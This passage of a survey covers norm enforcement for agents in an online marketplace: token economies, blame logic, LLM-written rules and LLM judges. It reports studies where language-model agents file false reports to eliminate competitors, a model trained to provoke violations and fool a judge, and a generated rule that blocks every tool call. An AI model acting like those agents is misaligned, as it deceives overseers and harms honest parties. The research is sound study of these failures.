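A fine works only if the agent stays to pay it. A seller that misses the deadline for order 1 could close its account at hour 48, register again under another name, and never pay the refund. A system that funds its monitoring from fines would also lose its income. Testerink notes that drivers rarely change their number plates to escape fines, but considers the problem more pressing in electronic markets.

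The token mechanism avoids this problem because it does not rely on fines. A seller caught with a copied photograph loses the listing and the token it used to post it, and could not recover either by returning under a new name. New agents also start with no tokens. If they started with two, a seller could post two listings, leave, and return for two more without checking anything.

This rule also stops honest newcomers from posting until they find a violation or receive another agent's fee by chance. A marketplace that wanted to attract sellers might prefer to ask each one for a deposit, which would also cover the refunds under N4.

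Collusion is harder to rule out. Two sellers might agree that one will post copied photographs so that the other can find them and collect the reward. Because the marketplace chooses both the checker and the payer at random, a group is as likely to pay a reward as to receive one. Alechina and colleagues also let the agents run the mechanism without a central organisation, by keeping public records of everyone's tokens. In the simplest version, the system stops if two agents disagree about a balance, so one malicious agent could shut it down by lying. To prevent this, Alechina and colleagues propose using established methods for reaching agreement. These work if fewer than a third of the agents are malicious, or with any number of malicious agents if the agents have suitable cryptography.

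Their simulations test whether tokens stay spread out enough for the mechanism to work. In the main one, 1,000 agents shared 2,000 tokens, volunteered when they had fewer than five, and broke the norm in 20% of posts. Over a million rounds, the token distribution stayed very close to the theory's prediction. With 100 agents, the largest deviation was about ten times greater, which the researchers thought might be tolerable. Even from the most unequal starting point they tried, the distribution came close to the prediction after about five rounds per agent.

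These results show that the token economy is stable if agents follow the strategy, but the simulated agents were programmed to follow it. Real agents might find a more profitable strategy.

### False reports by language-model agents

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, published in July 2026, tested how agents built on language models use a system for reporting each other. They created three simulated environments:

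| Environment | What agents do | What they compete for | Source of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Post advertisements | Votes from simulated users | Meta's advertising policies |
| Chatbot | Answer the same request as an opponent | Winning the users' vote | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
| Fishing | Catch fish from a shared lake | The number of fish caught | A United Nations fisheries code |

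Each run lasted up to 15 rounds, and the researchers repeated each setting with eight random seeds. Any agent could report another, and a removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the run. Half the agents were "good" and half "bad". To make the bad agents, the researchers trained some on bad advice and insecure computer code unrelated to the three environments, and instructed others to win at all costs. Some of the instructions also encouraged abuse of the reporting system.

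In the simplest version, one report was enough to remove an agent. The bad agents broke the norms more often than the good ones, as expected. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the bad agents trained on unrelated bad data also filed many false reports against competitors, without being trained or told to. Good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones.

In the fishing environment, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that an advertiser benefits from removing any competitor, while a fisher benefits most from removing those who take too many fish. Agents instructed to win at all costs filed false reports anyway, which ended the fishing runs within three rounds.

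These results depend on a language model that judged which agents had broken the norms. The researchers compared it with a more expensive judge, and the two agreed on 88.8% of agents in marketing, 80.8% in the chatbot environment and 81.5% in fishing. Most disagreements were violations the cheaper judge had missed. The second judge found violations by 13% of the agents the first had cleared in marketing, 28% in the chatbot environment and 37% in fishing. Some reports that the study counts as false may therefore have been correct. Missed violations are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because some bad agents in marketing wrote that they were reporting competitors to get rid of them.

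### Scoring the reporters

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four mechanisms that were more careful. In the first, called Checked, a small language model examines every report, and the system removes the target only if the model confirms a violation. The reporter faces no penalty for a false report, so it can try again in the next round. The second, Backfire, works the same way but removes the reporter if the model rejects the report. This deters abuse but punishes an honest mistake just as severely.

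The other two mechanisms give each reporter a reliability score. A report adds the reporter's score to a total for the target, and the small model checks the target only when that total reaches 2/3. The two mechanisms calculate the score differently:

```
RepVote:     (2 + confirmed) / (3 + confirmed + rejected)
EscRepVote:  (2 + confirmed) / (3 + confirmed + k × (1 + 2 + ... + rejected))
```

Under both RepVote and EscRepVote, a new agent has a score of 2/3, so it can trigger a check alone. Under RepVote, an agent can hide false reports among accurate ones, because its score is still 0.52 after ten confirmed and ten rejected reports. Under EscRepVote, each rejected report carries a larger penalty than the last, so with *k* set to 3 the same agent's score falls to 0.07. Triggering one check would then take ten reports at that score.

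The researchers measured how well each mechanism removed violators while sparing other agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. These are the results for the bad agents trained on unrelated data:

| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbot | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every report removes the target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
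| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

When the best and simplest mechanisms removed violators at the same rate, the best one wrongly removed half as large a share of the other agents. No mechanism was best in every setting, but EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent. Backfire did best in most settings where the instructions encouraged abuse, because bad agents there filed so many false reports that Backfire soon removed them. But it did worse than chance in the chatbot environment with bad agents trained on unrelated data.

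EscRepVote also used less computation for checks than Checked in eight of the 12 combinations, because it ignores many reports from unreliable agents.

No agents joined during these runs, so the experiments do not test what happens when a removed agent returns. Returning under a new name would reset its score to 2/3 and undo every penalty. The marketplace could start newcomers at 1/3, but then two new accounts could trigger a check together, and one owner could register both. A reliability score therefore needs something that discourages owners from opening new accounts, such as a deposit or an identity check.

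### Which assumptions are now in doubt?

The experiments did not use tokens, but they cast doubt on three assumptions behind the token mechanism.

**Checks have an objective answer.** The two judges disagreed about 11% to 19% of agents. This may be less of a problem for copied photographs, since a checker can present the original, but whether an advertisement is deceptive is often debatable. If claims are hard to verify, a checker can profit by reporting everything. Suppose 20% of listings break the rule, and a verifier accepts every correct claim and 10% of false ones. An honest checker earns one token per check on average. One that reports every listing without looking earns 1.4:

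```
(0.2 × 5) + (0.8 × 0.1 × 5) = 1.4
```

The mechanism would then need a penalty for rejected claims, like the one in EscRepVote.

In the model by Alechina and colleagues, an agent's benefit depends only on its own posts and the cost of checking, so it does not gain when others fail. But sellers of similar goods also gain when a competitor's listing disappears, which gives them a second reason to make false claims.

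The proofs assume that agents' preferences are known and stable, with each agent weighing costs and benefits in a fixed way. In the experiments, training on unrelated data changed how agents used the reporting system, and an operator who knew only the agents' assigned goals could not have predicted this. Alechina and colleagues discuss agents that act irrationally or maliciously, but do not formally prove that the whole mechanism would withstand them.

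The token mechanism also has two protections that the reporting system lacked. It picks the checker at random, so a seller cannot choose to inspect its main competitor. And if a false claim succeeds, the competitor loses one listing instead of its place in the market. An experiment that gave tokens to language-model agents could show how much these protections help.

### Who is to blame for a missed deadline?

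Even an accurate report of a violation may name a party that was not at fault. Suppose the seller packed order 1 at hour 30, but the courier did not collect it until hour 50. The log contains no dispatch by hour 48, so the monitor reports that the seller violated N1.

Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues (2023), in *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame*, present a logic that can assign blame in such cases. It covers contracts between two parties who act in steps. At each step, the monitor records which actions each party attempts, and a joint action succeeds only if both attempt it. For the seller's obligation to hand over a parcel, the rules give these results:

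| Seller attempts the handover | Courier attempts the handover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Obligation fulfilled |
| Yes | No | Courier to blame |
| No | Yes | Seller to blame |
| No | No | Seller to blame |

In the last row, only the seller is to blame because the duty is the seller's. If the seller does not attempt the handover, the courier has no duty to cooperate.

A contract can also give the parties a second chance. In one of the paper's examples, two robots must lift a package together, and if one fails to help, they try again. The courier's contract could similarly allow one collection at hour 30 and a second attempt at hour 45. If the courier misses both while the seller is ready, the courier is to blame. If the courier misses the first and the seller has nothing ready at the second, the seller is to blame for the final violation. Kharraz and colleagues also define a mistake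 score, which counts each party's failures separately, so the marketplace would still have a record of the courier's missed collection.

Unlike the permissions in earlier sections, a permission in this logic is a right that the other party must not obstruct. The seller still cannot violate N3, but a courier whose system rejected the seller's message containing the address would violate the seller's right to send it.

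Both parties or neither may be to blame for a violation. Suppose the seller must hand over a parcel and obtain a signature, both of which need the courier's cooperation. If the seller doesn't bring the parcel and the courier refuses to sign, both have caused a violation. If one rule requires a handover and another forbids it at the same moment, a violation is unavoidable and, under the logic, nobody is to blame.

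The logic identifies who caused a violation but not whether they intended it, so a courier delayed by an accident gets the same verdict as one who ignored the booking. Real orders also involve more than two parties and do not proceed in synchronised steps. *A trace based model for multiparty contracts* attributes each breach to a set of parties, which would suit a late order involving a seller, a courier and a warehouse.

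To assign blame, the marketplace would also have to record attempts, which its present log leaves out. A parcel locker that records when the seller deposits the goods and when the courier opens the door would provide better evidence than the seller's or courier's own account, since each has a reason to blame the other. The marketplace could still require the seller to refund the buyer under N4, and let the seller recover the fee from the courier if the locker's records show that the parcel was ready on time.

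## Can a language model write the rules or judge the events?

Few marketplace managers could write N1 to N4 in the event calculus, and a logician might not know that couriers sometimes drop out and need replacing. A language model could help by translating plain English into rules once, before the monitor runs, or by reading the norms and the log each time and deciding itself whether a norm was violated.

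### How genRTEC writes rules

With genRTEC, which Kouvaras and colleagues published in September 2026, the user sends a model a series of prompts:

1. **Prompt R** teaches the language of RTEC. It explains eight predicates, such as initiatedAt and holdsFor, and two built-in events that mark the start and end of a fluent's intervals.
2. **Prompt S** gives the syntax for RTEC's two ways of defining a fluent, by events or by intervals. For each, the prompt shows two English descriptions with their translations.
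3. **Prompt E** lists the events of the application and their meanings. For the marketplace, these would include pay(O) and dispatch(O).
4. **Prompt B**, which is optional, lists background facts the rules may use.
5. **Prompts G** describe the fluents one at a time, and the model answers each with rules.

Prompts R and S stay the same for every application, and nobody corrects the model's answers along the way. For N4, a G prompt could read: "The seller starts to owe a refund when the deadline passes, provided that the order is still awaiting dispatch. The duty ends when the seller refunds the fee."

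Kouvaras and colleagues found that the model writes better rules when the description numbers the alternatives and the prompt tells the model to reuse fluents it has already defined. The model tends to write inconsistent rules if a description mentions a fluent that a later prompt will define and the user doesn't say so. The user doesn't need to know logic, but still has to decide what the norm means. For example, the prompt for N4 above doesn't specify whether a dispatch at exactly hour 48 is on time.

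### How good were the rules?

Kouvaras and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on seven applications, with five runs each. The applications were three protocols (NetBill, voting and argumentation), ship monitoring, city transport, surveillance video and clinical guidelines. The hand-written rule sets used for comparison contained 9 to 32 rules.

The researchers measured predictive accuracy by running RTEC on the same data, once with the generated rules and once with the hand-written ones, and comparing the intervals. They also measured RTEC's reasoning time and scored how similar the two sets of rules were, which indicates how much correction the generated rules need.

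In each of the six applications with data, at least one model had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. Claude was perfect on NetBill, voting, transport and video, and just short of perfect on ships. GPT, but not Claude, was perfect on argumentation. With few exceptions, the most accurate rules ran about as fast as the hand-written ones. But without hand-written rules for comparison, the operators of a marketplace could not tell which model to trust.

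The hand-written rules for five of the applications are public, so the models may have seen them in training. The researchers wrote the rules for argumentation and clinical guidelines themselves and kept them private. The models also did well on these two applications. GPT got a perfect score on argumentation and nearly perfect similarity on clinical guidelines, so memorization cannot explain all of the results.

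### How a small error changes a verdict

In the argumentation protocol, a concession takes effect if either it is not open to objection or nobody objects to it. Claude sometimes wrote a single rule that required both conditions, so a concession that was not open to objection had no effect if somebody objected anyway.

The same mistake could affect N3. Suppose the marketplace extends N3 so that the seller may disclose the address to the assigned courier or to anyone the buyer has approved. This takes two rules:

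```
allowed(O, X, T) if holdsAt(assigned(X, O)=true, T).
allowed(O, X, T) if holdsAt(approved(X, O)=true, T).
```

A model that turned "or" into "and" would write one:

```
allowed(O, X, T) if
    holdsAt(assigned(X, O)=true, T),
    and holdsAt(approved(X, O)=true, T).
```

At hour 5, the recipient is the assigned courier, but the log contains no approval from the buyer. The two correct rules allow the message, while the single rule marks it as a violation of N2. Sellers would soon complain about this error.

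A missing rule can be harder to notice. In the voting protocol, Gemini left out the rule that clears everyone's vote when a new round begins, so old votes could affect later results. If a model left out the rule that ends a courier's assignment, a courier the marketplace had replaced would still count as assigned. The monitor would miss any disclosure to that courier, and no seller would have a reason to report it.

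Some errors affect speed more than verdicts. In NetBill, GPT and Gemini sometimes added the merchant as an extra argument to a duty that the consumer owes to a payment server. RTEC still computed the right intervals, but it had to consider every pair of consumer and merchant, which slowed it substantially. With 1,000 consumers and 100 merchants, there are 100,000 combinations for each product instead of 1,000. The accuracy score also fell because the duty no longer matched the hand-written version.

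Translation errors do more damage in a system that blocks actions. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn airline and retail policies into rules that control an agent's tool calls. The instruction to authenticate the user before any action became a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no conversation could get past that point.

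Automatic checks against the tools' descriptions repaired or rejected 29 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of the 53 for the retailer. After all the compiler's steps, only 10 rules remained for the airline and 5 for the retailer. A larger model made similar mistakes, and 6 of its 91 candidates relied on a tool argument that did not exist.

Yu and colleagues also replayed rules on old transcripts and found one that would have refused 96% of the calls it applied to in successful runs. The marketplace could replay its rules on its log in the same way. The message at hour 5 would expose the "and" error, but the replay would not reveal the missing rule because the log contains no replaced courier.

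### Checking norms before use

Designers can also look for mistakes without a log. SLEEC rules express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements in a restricted form of English that lawyers, doctors and philosophers have learned to write. One rule for a care robot is:

```
when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
unless underDressed
```

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, translate such rules into logic and have a solver search for traces that reveal a problem. The current tool, which Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) describe in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, checks for five:

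| Problem | Meaning | Marketplace example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering a rule always leads to a violation | N4, because only a violation of N1 triggers it |
| Situational conflict | In some situation, the agent cannot obey every rule | A court orders the seller to disclose an address before dispatch |
| Insufficiency | An agent can obey every rule and still do harm | The seller sells the address after dispatch |
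| Over-restriction | No agent can do something useful without breaking a rule | Without N3, the courier cannot get the address before dispatch |
| Redundancy | Removing a rule allows nothing new | "Dispatch within 72 hours", alongside N1 |

To test the 72-hour rule, the solver searches for a trace that breaks it but satisfies all the other rules. No such trace exists, because a seller who misses the 72-hour deadline has already missed the 48-hour one, so the 72-hour rule is redundant.

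Kolyakov and colleagues give an example of a situational conflict. A care robot must call the emergency services within 300 seconds of a smoke alarm, but must not call them for a person lying on the floor who does not agree to the call. If the alarm sounds while that person is on the floor, the robot must break one of the rules. The tool reports the situation and highlights the conflicting clauses.

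*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends resolving conflicts before running the other checks, because the solver excludes conflicting situations when it searches for harmful or useful behaviour. Redundancy comes last because it is the least serious problem.

The conflict reported for N4 is a false alarm, since repair obligations exist to deal with violations. SLEEC rules let the designer avoid it by joining N1 and N4 with "otherwise", as in "dispatch within 48 hours, otherwise refund within 24 hours". Like the combined SCIFF rule, the joined rule would keep the monitor from detecting late dispatches, so the designer should use it only for these checks.

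Eight people, including a lawyer, an ethicist and a doctor, wrote 233 rules for nine systems such as care robots and drones. Feng and colleagues counted 62 problems in the rules, while Kolyakov and colleagues later put the number at 40. By either count, experts often write rules that need correcting.

These checks could also find both translation errors in N3, but only if someone had thought of the relevant cases first. The over-restriction check would expose the "and" error if the designer had listed sending the address to the assigned courier as something sellers must be able to do. The insufficiency check would expose the missing rule if the designer had listed disclosure to a former courier as a harm.

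A rule can pass every check and still be ambiguous. In *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) convert SLEEC rules into a program that runs alongside a firefighting drone. Under one rule, the drone must sound an alarm when its camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home, unless the temperature is above 35°C, in which case it has no duty. The rule is unclear when the temperature is above 35°C and nobody is nearby. According to the paper, the last true condition takes priority, which suggests the drone has no duty, but the published program sounds the alarm.

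### Asking a model for the verdict

The marketplace could avoid translation by giving a model the norms and the log and asking whether the seller complied. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested such judges on 2,160 conversations in which an agent handled airline or retail requests. The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read each conversation and the agent's tool calls. When asked twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But its verdict matched the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, in only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 92% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures.

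Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations. In 11 of them, the agent had changed the database when it should have refused, for instance by cancelling a booking that the policy did not allow it to cancel. In 55, the agent did everything right. Im compared several judges with a simple check that used one known fact about each task, whether it called for a change to the database:

| Method | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
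|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy text | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy text | 0 | 40 |
| Simple check | 0 | 2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, caught more of the forbidden changes. When given the policy text, it caught all of them, but it also marked most of the correct conversations as failures.

The simple check was certain to catch all 11, because Im defined them as changes in tasks that called for none. It missed 29 of the 53 conversations where the agent made the wrong decision about changing data, mostly because the agent made a needed change but got its content or timing wrong. A live marketplace would also have to supply the fact the check relies on, which is whether a task calls for a change.

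People also found policy compliance hard to judge. The two annotators agreed on it in 65% of conversations, and in 74% after they settled on a clearer criterion. Always answering "compliant" would match their final labels about 69% of the time, slightly more often than the simple check, the benchmark's scoring or GPT-4.1 mini did.

*AgentLTL* (2026) compared a judge with a formal check of whether an agent's answers were grounded in what its tools had returned. The two methods agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, only slightly more than the agreement of about 75% expected by chance, given that the judge accepted 6.4% of answers and the formal check 20.9%. The judge required support for every factual claim, so the disagreement does not show which method was wrong.

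Training an agent against a judge can make the judge less reliable. *PROBE* (2026) trained a model to provoke policy violations by other agents, using a judge to score some of the policies. For the policy against changing data without the user's confirmation, the judge's reported violations rose from 133 to 302 during one type of training, but a fixed check confirmed none of them. A seller who could try out messages on the marketplace's judge might similarly learn which ones it lets through.

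A language model judge can be cheap to run. Im paid $5.10 for GPT-4.1 mini to assess all 2,160 conversations with the policy text, about a quarter of a cent each. The delay can be a bigger problem than the expense. When Yu and colleagues had a model check every call that would change data, the average running time rose by 74%, while their rules took microseconds per decision.

### When are rules or judges better?

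The main advantage of fixed rules is that anyone can repeat the decision. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that the same inputs must always give the same result, because otherwise an auditor cannot reproduce a decision from the records. Rules can also show which condition led to the verdict. But a faulty rule gives the same wrong verdict every time, and *ToolGuardian* (2026), which checks agents' tools with logical rules, warns that a deterministic policy may still be wrong or incomplete.

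A model can apply terms that are hard to define formally. Suppose the marketplace adds a norm that listings must not be misleading. A model can consider the whole listing, whereas a list of banned phrases would miss a photograph that makes a small lamp look large and would flag a seller who quoted one of the phrases in a warning to buyers.

Many norms combine conditions that a program can check with conditions that require judgment. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but somebody has to judge whether a conflict is "material".

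Rhodes had four models sort 832 such conditions into those that a fixed check could settle and those that needed judgment. Their answers matched almost perfectly on clear cases, but not on conditions from regulations. Of 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and US financial guidance, GPT-4o classified 41 as checkable and Llama 3.1 classified 145. The order reversed on 73 rules for a credit agent, where GPT-4o classified 62 as checkable and Llama 3.1 classified 48.

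Among the conditions that all four models classified as checkable, the classification was correct for 97% of those from the regulations but 83% of those from the credit agent's rules. A model provided the reference answers for the regulations, though a smaller test with human labels found similar disagreement. The marketplace has few enough norms for a person to sort them.

Rhodes allows automatic checks only on database fields that the agent cannot write. For example, one of the credit agent's rules forbids it to set "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. A program can read this field, but because the agent writes it, the check would only confirm what the agent recorded. For N1, the restriction means using the courier's scan, not a "dispatched" button that the seller presses.

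### Letting a model label and rules decide

A hybrid uses a model to interpret text and rules to reach the verdict, as TRAC does with temporal logic. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FormalJudge*, illustrate their version with a trip to Paris. The user sets a budget of $800 and says that if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. FormalJudge then works as follows:

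1. A model breaks the request into facts to establish, such as the total cost and the arrival date.
2. Ordinary code reads the facts that are in structured records, and the model extracts the rest from text.
3. The software writes the conditions in Dafny, a language for programs that a computer can verify.
4. A solver checks them. The total of $750 is within the budget, but the hotel starts a day before arrival, so the trip fails.

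The example itself contains a translation error. The user asked for a hotel from the day of arrival, but the formula only requires the booking to start on or after that date, so a booking from 18 March would pass.

Zhou and colleagues compared FormalJudge with other ways of using the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, on the behaviour of seven agents. The ranges show the lowest and highest accuracy across those agents:

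| Test | Model judges directly | Model writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour | 53–72% | 59–72% | 72–84% |
| Following a user's constraints | 59–74% | 62–76% | 64–82% |
| Detecting deception | 61–71% | 70–80% | 90–97% |

A majority vote of three models, including Claude Opus 4.5, determined which answers counted as correct, so the table measures agreement with that panel. Zhou and colleagues credit formal proof for the advantage over Python, but the gain may come mostly from making the model establish each fact separately, since Python can compare 750 with 800 just as correctly once the facts are known. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the model's mistakes in breaking down the request or extracting facts.

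A hybrid remains auditable if it stores the model's answers. Kaptein and colleagues treat a call to a judging model as another step in the recorded trace. The marketplace could log an event such as "model labelled listing 12 as misleading", along with the model's version and the passage or photograph that led to the label. A fixed rule would then give the seller 24 hours to correct the listing. An auditor could rerun the rule and get the same verdict, and a seller could dispute the label without disputing the rule.

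N1 and N4 don't need a language model, because they depend on payments, dispatches, refunds and times that the marketplace already records. N2 could use one to detect messages where a seller describes where a buyer lives without quoting the address, such as "the blue house opposite the station". The model would label the message as a disclosure, and the rules for N2 and N3 would determine whether the seller was allowed to send it.
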